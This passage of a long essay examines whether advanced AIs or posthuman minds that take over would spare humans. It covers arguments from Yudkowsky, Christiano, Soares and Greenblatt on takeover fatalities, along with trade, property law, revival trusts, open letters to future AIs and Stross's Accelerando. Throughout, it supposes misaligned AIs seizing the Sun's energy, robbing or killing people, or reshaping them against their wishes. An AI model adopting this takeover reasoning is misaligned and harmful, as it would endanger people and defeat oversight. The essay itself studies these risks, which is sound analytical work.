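Yudkowsky compared this with the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, which he put at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing, but a stranger who asked for it shouldn't expect to get it, because Arnault would have to want something that the $77 would achieve, and being rich doesn't make him want it.

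One objection is that Arnault does give money to charity. Yudkowsky replied that he was not calling Arnault stingy. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 things, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Similarly, an advanced mind's general generosity would be unlikely to reach Earth unless something directed it there.

Another objection is that people would be asking to keep their sunlight, whereas the stranger is asking for a gift. Humans often feel this difference strongly, and many people who would never give a stranger $77 would also never steal it from him. Uploads might well keep that scruple. But a mind without it would only compare how much energy the shell collects with and without a gap, and the shell would collect slightly more without one.

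Yudkowsky also has to explain why any mind would want the last sliver of the Sun's energy. He argued that if a company built an AI that was content with one small solar panel in the woods, the company would call it a failure and build another. A lazy mind might build a servant that wasn't lazy, because that would take the least effort. And a mind with hundreds of preferences would want more energy if even one of them could always be satisfied a little better with it. The point about companies is convincing for AIs that people build to sell, but much less so for a civilisation that has already left people behind. The point about preferences is more general, though nobody knows how common such preferences would be.

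Yudkowsky added that the size of the solar system would hardly matter if a mind did care about people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so people need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about a thirtieth of a cent. Crops store only around 1 per cent of the light that falls on them, so growing the food would take about a hundred times as much energy, which is still only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

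Helping people would also take little energy. Ten caretaker machines for every person, each using as much power as a human body, would need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Sparing people by leaving Earth its natural sunlight would require less attention, but more than 20,000 times as much energy. A mind that cared about people but also wanted that sunlight might move everyone indoors.

### What else sparing would involve

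People would need more than sunlight to survive a wholly indifferent AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, listed further dangers. The AI could burn the living world for fuel even while harvesting the Sun. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival. Soares thought that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments, writing that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies use.

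Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought pollution was a more plausible danger than the loss of sunlight. Very rapid industrial growth could wreck the climate long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. To prevent this, advanced minds would have to build more slowly at first, and Christiano guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Even a short delay would leave fewer resources for a mind that wants to settle the universe, because cosmic expansion is carrying galaxies out of reach. Overall, he guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing everyone.

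Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that preserving Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroyed the rest of the biosphere would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might use a trillionth or even less. A mind that cared only slightly about people would therefore have a reason to choose a form of survival that many of the survivors would not have chosen.

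### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano mainly argued that an AI would gain so little by killing people that even a very weak preference about what happens to them would decide whether it did. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People would happily spend more than that on the environment, on aliens if they met any, on the proper treatment of fictional characters, or on gods they are fairly sure don't exist. To be confident that an AI would kill everyone for their resources, one would have to believe that it cared less about people than people care about any of these.

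In a related exchange, Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about what cows want, although cows have no power over them and evolution wasn't directed at producing this concern. AIs learn partly by imitating humans, in settings where treating people well earns approval, so he saw no reason to think they were much less likely to end up with some of it. He added that the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one favours weaker creatures. He admitted that his argument relied on a single species, and his opponents had no other species to cite either.

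Soares doubted that humans care about weaker creatures in the way Christiano described. He wrote that he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but would prefer to spend it on fish that ended up learning the meaning of friendship. Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help a weaker species, and could talk to it, would ask what it thought of their plan and try something else if it objected. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with alien values would keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

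Greenblatt tried to put numbers on this, though he warned that his notes were low-effort and the topic very speculative. He thought that if misaligned AIs (AIs that act badly against their developers' intentions) took over, there was about an 85 per cent chance they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care about people themselves, or expect a reward from someone else who did, such as aliens they met later. He put the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent, which left him about 70 per cent confident (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the motive would exist and suffice.

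He gave several reasons why a slight motive might fail. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay a serious loss. If AIs were racing one another and could not agree to stop, any AI that held back for people's sake might lose much of what it would otherwise have won. Or an AI might sincerely place a tiny value on human survival but never get round to acting on it. Human organisations are very bad at acting on priorities that small.

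Greenblatt estimated that about half of all people would die after a takeover, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He attributed less than two-thirds of that extinction risk to industrial growth, and the rest to the struggle for power and to AIs that actively wanted to harm people. If advanced minds left peacefully, most of the risk from a struggle would disappear, so the people left behind should have better odds than his totals suggest.

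The result depends heavily on the first step. One reader replied that he could not honestly put the chance of even slight care above 10 or 15 per cent. If the first step is 12.5 per cent instead of 85 and the second is unchanged, the chance that a slight motive both exists and suffices falls from 68 per cent to 10. Neither man had data that could settle which estimate was closer to the truth, so Greenblatt's arithmetic is mostly useful for showing where they disagree.

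Yudkowsky and Soares gave their fullest answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubted that an AI would come to care about people just because the idea appears in its training data. Even if it did, they argued, its concern might attach to something other than humans. An AI might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences might also distort its concern. Many people who love nature would still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it.

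An advanced mind might also care about actual people but satisfy that concern in ways they would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares gave three examples, which they did not intend as predictions. The mind could grant every wish within a fixed energy budget until somebody wished for everyone to die. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could upload everyone and then leave them alone, so that the first person to master the new environment became a permanent dictator. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in the earlier debates, asked why a mind that might keep a trillionth of its preferences for kindness wouldn't also keep a trillionth for enjoying its enemies' suffering.

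Most of these examples are a bigger problem for helping people than for sparing them. Granting wishes, governing people and uploading them all require a mind to interpret what people want, and it can get that wrong in many ways. Leaving them their planet requires much less interpretation. Someone worried about ruining an ant colony by improving it can walk around it. A mind that was unsure what people wanted, and cared about getting it right, would have a good reason to start by leaving them alone. But that reason would not restrain a mind that was sure it knew better, or one that cared about something only loosely related to people.

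### Dividing resources and maximising a sum

Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. Much of the debate about slight concern is over what a low weight would do, which depends on how a mind combines its preferences.

Suppose a mind divides its resources in proportion to the weights on its different concerns, as a household might put 5 per cent of its income aside for holidays. If the weight on the people left behind is w, they receive a share w of the Sun's output. Considering sunlight alone, the mind can spare Earth if

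w > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Now suppose a mind instead adds up the value of everything it achieves and picks whatever makes the total largest. Let the Sun's entire output, spent on the mind's other goals, be worth 1, and let V be the value of Earth's survival on the same scale before the mind applies its weight. If every unit of energy is equally useful, leaving the gap costs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the mind spares Earth only if

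w × V > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

These rules can give opposite results for the same weight. If a mind gives people a weight of one in a million and divides its resources, it sets aside about 2,200 times what it needs to spare Earth. If it instead maximises a sum and V is also one in a million, w × V is only 10⁻¹², and it takes the sunlight because other uses of the energy add more to the sum.

Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources a mind would devote to weaker creatures, which fits the dividing rule naturally. Yudkowsky's argument about a complete shell fits the sum better. People do some of both. They set money aside for charity without comparing every pound with every other use of it, but few would keep an expensive promise to someone they had almost stopped caring about.

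Diminishing returns lower the required weight less than one might hope. If value grows only with the square root of the energy a mind has, the last 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output is worth half as much as it would be if value grew in proportion to energy, so the required weight falls by half. A mind whose other goals could be completely satisfied would be much safer for those left behind, because extra sunlight would be worth nothing to it after that point.

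It also matters what the weight is on. Suppose a mind cares only about happy people, so that w is 1, and counts happy uploads as people. If an upload needed 100 watts, the sunlight that reaches Earth could run more than 200,000 times as many uploads as there are people alive now. This mind might take the sunlight purely out of benevolence. The people on Earth would be safe from it only if it cared about them in particular and not just about how many happy people there are.

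The formulas also show how long fading concern could keep protecting people. Suppose a mind's weight on the left behind starts at 1 and loses 1 per cent of its remaining value at each revision. After n revisions the weight is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after about 2,140 revisions. Earth keeps its sunlight until then under the dividing rule, but for only about 770 revisions under the sum with V at one in a million.

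Gradual fading is much less dangerous than the sudden loss of concern described earlier, which a mind had almost no chance of escaping over a thousand redesigns. After a thousand revisions, a gradually fading concern would still have 1/23,000 of its original weight, about 95,000 times what the dividing rule requires. It would fall to the required level after about 2,140 revisions, which would take less than six years at one revision a day.

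### One giver and one destroyer

If there were many advanced minds, a single generous one could help those left behind, as long as the others did not interfere. But sparing them would require every mind to hold back, or someone able to stop those that didn't. A single poacher can kill a rhino, for example, even though rhinos have rich protectors.

Suppose there are a hundred advanced minds, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing to help. The chance that at least one is willing is over 99 per cent. But if each has an independent 95 per cent chance of leaving Earth alone, the chance that all of them do so is only about 0.6 per cent. In practice their choices would probably not be independent, and they might enforce rules on one another. Without such rules, adding more minds makes it more likely both that at least one will offer help and that at least one will interfere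 with Earth in a way that makes help necessary.

Minds that each care only a little about those left behind could also pool their resources to help them. Wiblin describes an idea from Tom Davidson, a researcher on advanced AI, that superintelligence might help solve the free-rider problem for causes such as ending poverty, which many people care about a little but not enough to fund individually. For example, if protecting Earth takes 1,000 units of resources and each of 10,000 minds values it at one unit, no mind would protect it alone, but all of them would gain from a binding agreement to contribute a tenth of a unit each. Such an agreement would help with the total amount of resources as well as their division, though it still requires minds that place some value on the people left behind.

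### When people own the galaxies

The situation is different if humans still control the wealth. AIs might obey their owners, who might become so rich that everybody else was excluded and left behind. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed this possibility in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which he aimed at well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". He thinks such an outcome occupies only "a tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and plenty for everyone. Even if it happened, he argues, these readers would be fine. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander reckons the worst they could expect would be a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

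In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander explained the arithmetic behind the joke. If the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1 per cent of wealth is enough to keep people without capital as well off as they are today. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 per cent is enough. He notes that Americans now redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and about 25 per cent through government.

People already give things away, and this is a better reason for hope than the size of the solar system. The 2 per cent that goes to charity is about 44 million times the share of the Sun's output that Earth needs. It also seems a safer guide than the figure for government redistribution to a world in which nobody needs human workers. Governments redistribute partly because citizens can vote, strike and revolt. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces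 human labour would reduce society's incentives to care about people, while making existing powers more effective and more entrenched. Charity depends less on what the recipients can do in return.

Growth also wouldn't increase the supply of everything. With a hundred times as much wealth, people could buy far more machines, but Earth would have the same amount of coastline. If the new rich wanted to live on the coast, people whose incomes had only kept pace with today's prices could lose their homes there to higher bidders. They would need protection for the place where they live as well as money.

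Other critics doubt that human ownership would survive. According to *On owning galaxies*, property always depends on someone's power to defend it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took their gold. Even an AI that truly had humanity's interests at heart would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed at the Singularity. *Dos Capital* includes a remark from Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

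Alexander replied in the comments on *On owning galaxies* that he was defending only one of many possible scenarios. He agreed that nobody would get anything if AIs were misaligned. But AIs might follow the written specifications that companies give them, which include an instruction not to break the law. Money and property could then survive simply because nobody had time to replace them. This defence is reasonable, but his argument about charity then depends on humans keeping control, because a billionaire's pledge would have no force if they lost it.

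Even with humans in control, powerful people may want to lord it over others, as one participant in these debates put it, as well as be generous. They could satisfy both wishes at little expense. Today their need for workers and soldiers often limits how far they can dominate people. Someone who no longer needed either could give everyone a moon on condition that they knelt whenever he visited. Alexander's figures show that the gift would be affordable, but not what conditions would come with it.

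*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) objects to a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and leave a permanent underclass, even though that underclass is rich by 2026 standards. The wealthy gain control there because people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, and the essay argues that whoever sets up the system could design it differently. The choice would matter most to people not yet born. Someone who trades a galaxy for a house may be quite happy with the exchange, but their descendants would have no galaxy and might have to share the house.

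## Trade, law and usefulness as reasons to help

An advanced mind that cared even slightly about the people it left behind might spare them, because sparing them would take so little. If it did not care at all, their survival would depend on its self-interest. It might gain from trading with them, keeping to laws that also protected them, or having living humans around for a purpose nothing else could serve.

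### What trade can guarantee

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to think that the weak can trade with the strong. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo published the principle in 1817, and Yudkowsky illustrated it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

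| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both gain because the time needed to make one hotdog would yield 2¼ buns in Freedonia but only 1½ in Sylvania. Any exchange rate between those two figures leaves both countries better off, and Yudkowsky uses two buns per hotdog.

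Yudkowsky wanted to show what the principle leaves out. It compares trading with leaving each other alone, and it assumes that both countries will go on existing. Freedonia gains one hour by trading, but if seizing Sylvania's fields would save it two hours, even after the effort of taking them, it would do better to seize them. He pointed out that Europeans in the Americas did not always gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from their land.

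Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Suppose a machine that runs on 100 watts can do any work a person can. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would need 500 watts of sunlight to power it, but growing one person's food takes about 10,000. If the machine itself costs next to nothing, nobody will pay the person more than the machine costs to run, so a day's work will buy about a twentieth of a day's food. The person would starve despite still having a comparative advantage in something. Yudkowsky's own example was horses, which went to the glue factory once cars could replace them.

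Trade could keep people alive if advanced minds were short of something people did not use. The online discussion *AI Rights for Human Safety* includes the example of an AI that is better than people at every task and cares most about finding prime numbers. If it has too few computer chips, it may use them all to find primes and pay people to look after its servers, perhaps with a vaccine it can make easily and they badly want. But this lasts only while chips are the bottleneck. If the AI could get more chips by covering farmland with factories and solar panels, it would want the land people need for food.

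Grace (2023) responds to the common objection that advanced minds wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. Humans don't hire ants because nobody can explain a job to them or hold them to an agreement. Advanced minds could talk to people, at least about simple bargains.

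Grace admitted, though, that AI might eventually do everything people can do, and that people would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. People could still offer to get out of the way, but that would be worth no more to the AI than the trouble of removing them by force, and it would help them only if they had somewhere else to go.

### Law as a substitute for affection

People whose work is worthless can still live on what they own, as long as nobody takes it. The American economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, argued that the safety of their property should matter more to people than whether future robots share their values. He compared choosing robots to choosing a country to retire to. Most people would look for a place with people they liked, low prices and safety from theft, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. If robots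 kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves, he wrote, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

Some of his readers thought the robots would kill everyone. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, asking why today's workers do not rob and kill retired people, who are outnumbered and no longer produce much. One reason is that such an attack would be hard to organise, because the victims would hear of it early and have friends and relatives everywhere. Another is that anyone who joined in would wonder which group would be next.

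The fear of being next can be surprisingly strong when the victims own little. Suppose that robbing the left behind would increase each advanced mind's wealth by a fraction g, but would also weaken the law enough to create an extra chance q that it later lost everything. On average, robbery pays only if

(1 + g)(1 − q) > 1.

If people own only the sunlight that reaches Earth and advanced minds own the rest of the Sun's output, g is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An extra one-in-a-billion chance of ruin would then be enough to deter the minds from robbing people. If people owned half of everything, g would be 1, and robbery would be worthwhile unless the extra chance of ruin was at least one in two. The law would therefore protect people who own a planet better than people who own half the reachable galaxies, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to secure the future by owning as much of it as possible.

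Advanced minds that never rob people could still outbid them for scarce things. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who feared that minds with the wrong values would be disastrous for people. Hanson pointed out that similar values can make matters worse when something is scarce, so people who love sea views are better off if their rich neighbours prefer mountains. He thought that modest savings and secure property could still keep many descendants alive, because investments have long paid high returns.

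Other writers want to extend the law to AIs now, before any gap opens. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI with something to lose would then have a reason to keep the peace. Guive Assadi says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that their version relies on AIs wanting to hire people, while his own does not. He thinks AIs would protect the property even of people who did no work, because the AIs would want their own property to be safe.

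### When robbing people would be safe

This argument depends on q, the extra risk that robbers would bring on themselves. Beekeepers take honey without worrying that their neighbours will start robbing one another, because they distinguish so clearly between bees and neighbours that they don't treat robbing bees as evidence of how neighbours will behave. If advanced minds distinguished as clearly between themselves and people, q could be zero, and then any gain would make robbing people worthwhile.

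*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that AIs would probably distinguish between taking property from humans and taking it from each other. Farmers drove nomads off their land, and English landowners enclosed the commons, because the land could produce much more under its new users. A landowner had much less to gain by enclosing another landowner's fields. In the same way, AIs would gain little by robbing each other, since they could copy each other's improvements, but they could gain a lot by taking resources from people who used them inefficiently.

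*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains more fully what holds such a system together. Law works because a large majority commits to siding with whoever is attacked, so plotters have to win over most of that majority without anyone reporting them. The number of weak people does not matter as long as there are many strong ones who distrust each other. The system fails if one mind becomes more powerful than all the rest combined. It can also fail if everyone expects protection to stop at some obvious boundary, because robbing those outside it then looks like a special case rather than the start of wider robbery.

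The same essay warns against relying on the example of left-handed people. Nobody robs them, but this might be because most people are kind to them, and advanced minds may lack that kindness. A better test is how societies treat people the majority dislikes. Such people often lose property under some legal pretext, though the essay's guess is that they still do better than they would without law.

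In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi uses the example of Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. But Alaska's earlier history counts against this explanation. The United States bought it from Russia in 1867 without asking the people who already lived there, and robbing these outsiders did not make Americans doubt their own title deeds.

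Assadi considers three arrangements that could replace a property system that includes people. One superintelligence might own everything. AIs that coordinate far better than people might respect only each other's property. Or AIs might exclude people simply because they aren't AIs. He thinks a single owner would require a very sudden leap in AI ability, and he gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance to the kind of explosion that could cause one.

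He replies to the second that even perfectly rational minds would hide information from each other and struggle to bind their future selves, so they would still need property rules. He adds that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet doesn't rob him. His argument shows that advanced minds would need rules, but not that the rules would have to cover people. Amazon and the ice cream seller are subject to the same legal system, which neither controls, while advanced minds might write their own.

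Assadi's answer to the third is that most possible dividing lines never lead to war, and that gradual development would produce many mixed groups of people and AIs. He admits that history looks worse when a powerful, clearly separate society suddenly meets a weak one. His worst case is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where colonists killed most of the Aboriginal inhabitants and exiled the survivors. (He writes that the population died out, but many of their descendants live there today.)

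Advanced minds might also outgrow law as humans know it. Humans forget things, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, and fixed rules help them work around these weaknesses. The abstract for *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, concludes that agents without such weaknesses "have less reason to value the rule of law". Such minds might instead settle each case on its merits, which would suit people only if the minds thought human interests mattered.

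Hanson and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* both recommend mixing people and machines and putting them under the same institutions, to blur the boundary between them. The left behind would find this advice hard to follow, because most of them did not mix. A retired person today has children and friends among the workers, but someone who refused enhancement three generations ago may have nobody among the advanced minds. Property law would best protect people who live among the advanced minds from the start, and would offer very little protection to a sleeper who wakes after those minds have gone.

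### Promises to people who are asleep

Law can stop advanced minds from taking what people have, but it doesn't oblige them to give anything unless they have promised to. People could obtain promises while the minds about to leave still need their money, work or consent. But once the minds have left and no longer need anything, they have little reason to keep their word. Assadi, writing in a different context, calls this a commitment problem, in which parties who would both gain from a bargain may fail to make one because they can't bind their future selves. The simplest remedy is to get the help before the minds leave, for example by having them finish an asteroid defence rather than promise to build one later.

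Cryonics patients can't use that remedy. Cryonics organisations cool people's bodies or brains after legal death and store them in liquid nitrogen, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Patients pay in advance, often through life insurance, and some also leave money in a trust to live on if they are revived. They are the nearest real equivalent of Vinge's sleepers, but they need somebody to revive them, whereas a bobble opens by itself.

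Suppose a woman leaves $100,000 in a revival trust. If it earns 3 per cent a year above inflation, it will be worth about $37 million after 200 years. If the trustees take 1 per cent of the fund each year, it will be worth about $5 million. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that a war, a fraud or a change in the law destroys the fund, it has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 years.

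The terms of the trust could matter more than its growth. Trustees who collect a fee for every year she stays frozen have a reason to leave her frozen. She would do better to promise most of the fund to whoever revives her. Even a mind that didn't care about her would then have a reason to revive her, if it wanted the money, revival took fewer resources than the money could buy, and a court would enforce the payment.

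The woman can't go to court herself, so she depends on others wanting trusts in general to be reliable. Advanced minds might want that too. One that left on a thousand-year journey would need somebody to look after its property, and it would not want trustees stealing from people who were away. Hanson's argument would then apply to her trust as well. But if advanced minds had no use for trusts, they could cancel hers without alarming anyone.

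Her legal position is also weak. The dead can't own property, and many legal systems have limited how long a private trust may last, although some American states have abolished the limit. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* lists the dead, along with criminals and hated minorities, among those most people wouldn't mind robbing. If someone revived her by scanning her brain and running it as an upload, trustees who wanted to keep the money could claim that the upload was a copy and the real beneficiary was still dead. A careful lawyer would define in the trust deed what counts as reviving her, but no lawyer today can foresee all the possibilities.

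### Letters to minds that do not exist yet

A few people have tried to persuade future AIs that humans are worth keeping. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, describes earlier attempts, including pictures made of digits by the artist George Widener, who hoped that an AI able to solve them would spare people for their entertainment value. Turchin's own message includes around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. He addresses it mainly to a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He expects such an AI to read whatever humans have written about AI. He estimates that publishing the message raised humanity's chance of survival by about 1 per cent.

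In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an open letter of the same kind, asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity even if it was not friendly towards people. Chakrabarti (2025) reworked it as the *Epistle to the Successor*, keeping some passages word for word and extending the plea to the rest of life on Earth. These letters also suggest that the superintelligence reading them may be inside a simulation that tests how it treats people.

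Their main practical argument is about option value, the value of being able to decide later. A mind about to rebuild whole planets can expect to learn a great deal, and it might discover a use for people that it can't yet imagine. It can always change its mind about keeping people, but if it kills them, it may be unable to bring them back, or may find that doing so takes far more resources than keeping them would have. Turchin values people's atoms at less than one part in 10¹¹ of what the AI could have, so he thinks even a tiny chance that people will prove useful is worth more than the atoms.

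However, the option value of keeping people shrinks as a mind learns. Suppose that keeping people takes 1 unit of resources and recreating them from records would take 50. If the mind has a 3 per cent chance of needing them, keeping them saves an expected 1.5 units, so the mind should keep them. Once it has learned enough to put the chance at 1 per cent, the expected saving is half a unit, which is less than keeping them takes, so it should not. Better technology for recreating people would also reduce the option value. The argument therefore works best for the young, ignorant mind that Turchin considered, whereas those who stayed behind would be dealing with older minds that had already done most of their learning.

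Turchin argues that an AI has reason to spare people, because it could still kill them later but couldn't undo killing them. But as Soares pointed out, people who are still alive might build a rival. The AI also couldn't recover the sunlight that fell on their fields while it waited.

Turchin also suggests that an AI could treat kindness as insurance. If it used a millionth of its resources to help people, and this raised its own chance of survival by more than a millionth, it would gain more than it gave up. An AI that controlled a whole galaxy would then give people the energy of about 100,000 stars. The argument doesn't require the AI to feel affection for people, but someone making it would have to explain why kindness would protect the AI better than any other use of the same resources, such as more sensors or a spare copy of itself.

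Chakrabarti's letter also makes a more positive case. Information seems to be rare in the universe and plentiful on Earth. Humans may think in ways that a machine does not. A few produce ideas nobody could have expected, and the rest maintain the civilisation that makes those few possible. Humans are also a real example of evolved intelligent life, which could be useful to a mind that later met another such species.

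A mind could get much of this from records. It might store books, genomes and brain scans and let the living people go. Records can't answer every unforeseen question, so it might want some living people as well, but it would hardly need eight billion. The uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so a random sample of 10,000 people would give most averages to within about 1 per cent of the usual variation between individuals. It would need a larger population to include rare geniuses, if human genius still impressed it.

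People who are valuable as data may also be treated badly. Scientists feed laboratory mice and protect them from cats, but few people would want to be one. A mind that kept humans to study them would have reasons to prevent their extinction, and perhaps also to expose some of them to war or grief to see how they reacted.

Chakrabarti concedes that a sufficiently advanced reader will probably know all these arguments and may be able to refute them. But he hopes his letter will end up in AI training data. It might then shape an AI's values while they are still forming, even if no finished superintelligence ever found it convincing. In that case, the letter would work by making an AI care about people, rather than by giving an AI that doesn't care a reason to help.

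### An economy that people cannot join

In *Accelerando*, a novel in nine linked sections, the British writer Charles Stross imagined a world where trade and law stop protecting ordinary people. The first section appeared in 2001 and the complete novel in 2005, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles*. The essay *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* presents long extracts from the novel as a picture of what might happen if AI advanced gradually and no single mind took over. Hanson and Assadi expect property law to hold under those conditions.

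It holds for a few decades. Then companies become self-aware and prey on one another, and a system called Economics 2.0 replaces capitalism because it allocates resources better. People can't fully take part in it without surgery that makes them no longer human. Meanwhile, the posthumans take apart Mercury, Venus and Mars to build computers, which eventually block so much sunlight that Earth's plants begin to die. As in Yudkowsky's argument about land and labour, people own a planet that would be worth far more if it were turned into computers than anything they can make on it.

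Hanson's argument overlooks that secure property protects people from theft but not from bargains they can't understand. A guide for refugees arriving on Saturn warns them that signing a contract with anyone who runs Economics 2.0 is legal but stupid. Human law partly protects children from such bargains by letting them get out of many of the contracts they sign. Those left behind might need the same protection, and only cleverer minds could judge which contracts to cancel.

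Many of the new arrivals are reconstructions of historical people, whom the posthumans built from documents and descendants' genes, possibly to study them. The posthumans experienced the reconstructed people's lives and then threw the people out. On Saturn, a reconstructed person may take a dead original's name but has no claim to the original's property or contracts. A cryonics patient with a generous trust could lose her claim to it if courts treated her the same way.

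Stross's story depends on two assumptions that Hanson could reject: that people can't hire a trustworthy adviser who understands the new economy, and that the posthumans need the matter of the inner planets badly enough to ruin Earth for it. The refugees on Saturn still survive, because charities give them bodies, food and housing, and a superhuman mind that likes human company helps to run their city. But their home may be safe mainly because the posthumans haven't had time to dismantle it yet, since taking apart a gas giant would require thousands of years.

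## Treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated by superiors

Affection, trade and law all become less reliable protection as the gap between advanced minds and people widens. Vinge remembered a rule from Good that a mind should treat its inferiors as it would want its own superiors to treat it. This rule might work however wide the gap becomes, because it directs a powerful mind's attention to those above it.

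### From Seneca to Good

In the 60s CE, Seneca, a Roman philosopher who owned slaves, wrote to his friend Lucilius, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." The line is from the letter now numbered 47, as translated in *On Master and Slave*.

Seneca gave two reasons. One was that slaves and masters come from the same stock, breathe the same air and die the same death. The other was that they could change places. The massacres in the time of Marius, a general in Rome's civil conflicts, ruined many well-born young men who had expected to become senators. In Canina Littera's *Live kindly with your servants* (2023), fortune makes one of them a shepherd and another a janitor. Seneca imagined a reader objecting that he had no master, and replied that the reader was young and might get one yet, and that Hecuba, the queen of Troy, had become a captive late in life. In Sententiae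 Antiquae's *Seneca on the Treatment of Slaves* (2018), he advises a master who thinks about how much he may do to a slave to remember that his own master may do as much to him. Seneca's own superior, the emperor Nero, ordered him to commit suicide in 65 CE.

Vinge credited the modern version, the Meta-Golden Rule, to Good, but he could not find where Good had published it. In a note to his essay, he asked readers for help and said he clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) does not state the rule, but it does describe a situation where the rule would be relevant. Good thought a selfish machine might refuse to design a much better one that would replace it, so he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead. A machine that did agree to build its own superior would have reason to care how superiors treat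 inferiors.

Good elsewhere compared building such machines to playing with fire, which had once helped people keep "the other animals at bay". Arthur C. Clarke quoted him in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968) and answered that people might now be the other animals. Seneca's warning about changing places would then apply to the whole human species.

Vinge brought up the rule while worrying about minds of roughly human ability that greater minds might use as components. Some might only process signals, and others might be very similar to people but so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital. He called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

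### The missing step

The argument for the rule is roughly that an advanced mind, having far outgrown people, knows how much minds can differ and can't be sure that no other mind is as far above it. An older civilisation might live elsewhere, the mind's own successors might outgrow it, or somebody might be running its whole world as a simulation. It would want any such superior to spare it, and that superior would face the same uncertainty about minds above its own. So the mind has a reason to follow the policy it would want its superior to follow.

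Wanting to be treated well by its superiors doesn't by itself give a mind a reason to treat its inferiors well. A driver who is late wants everyone else to give way, but this gives him no reason to give way to them. There has to be some link between how a mind treats those below it and how those above it treat that mind. The link could be moral or prudential, or it could be a correlation between the choices of minds that reason alike.

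The moral connection is impartiality, which Seneca appealed to when he wrote that slaves and masters share an origin. An impartial mind gives no extra weight to its own position, so it can choose a rule as if it didn't know which position it would occupy. If advanced minds take all the sunlight, the left behind lose everything, whereas sparing them takes only the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output calculated earlier. If each side values what it has equally, a mind choosing in ignorance should prefer sparing unless its chance of being left behind is below about one in 2.2 billion.

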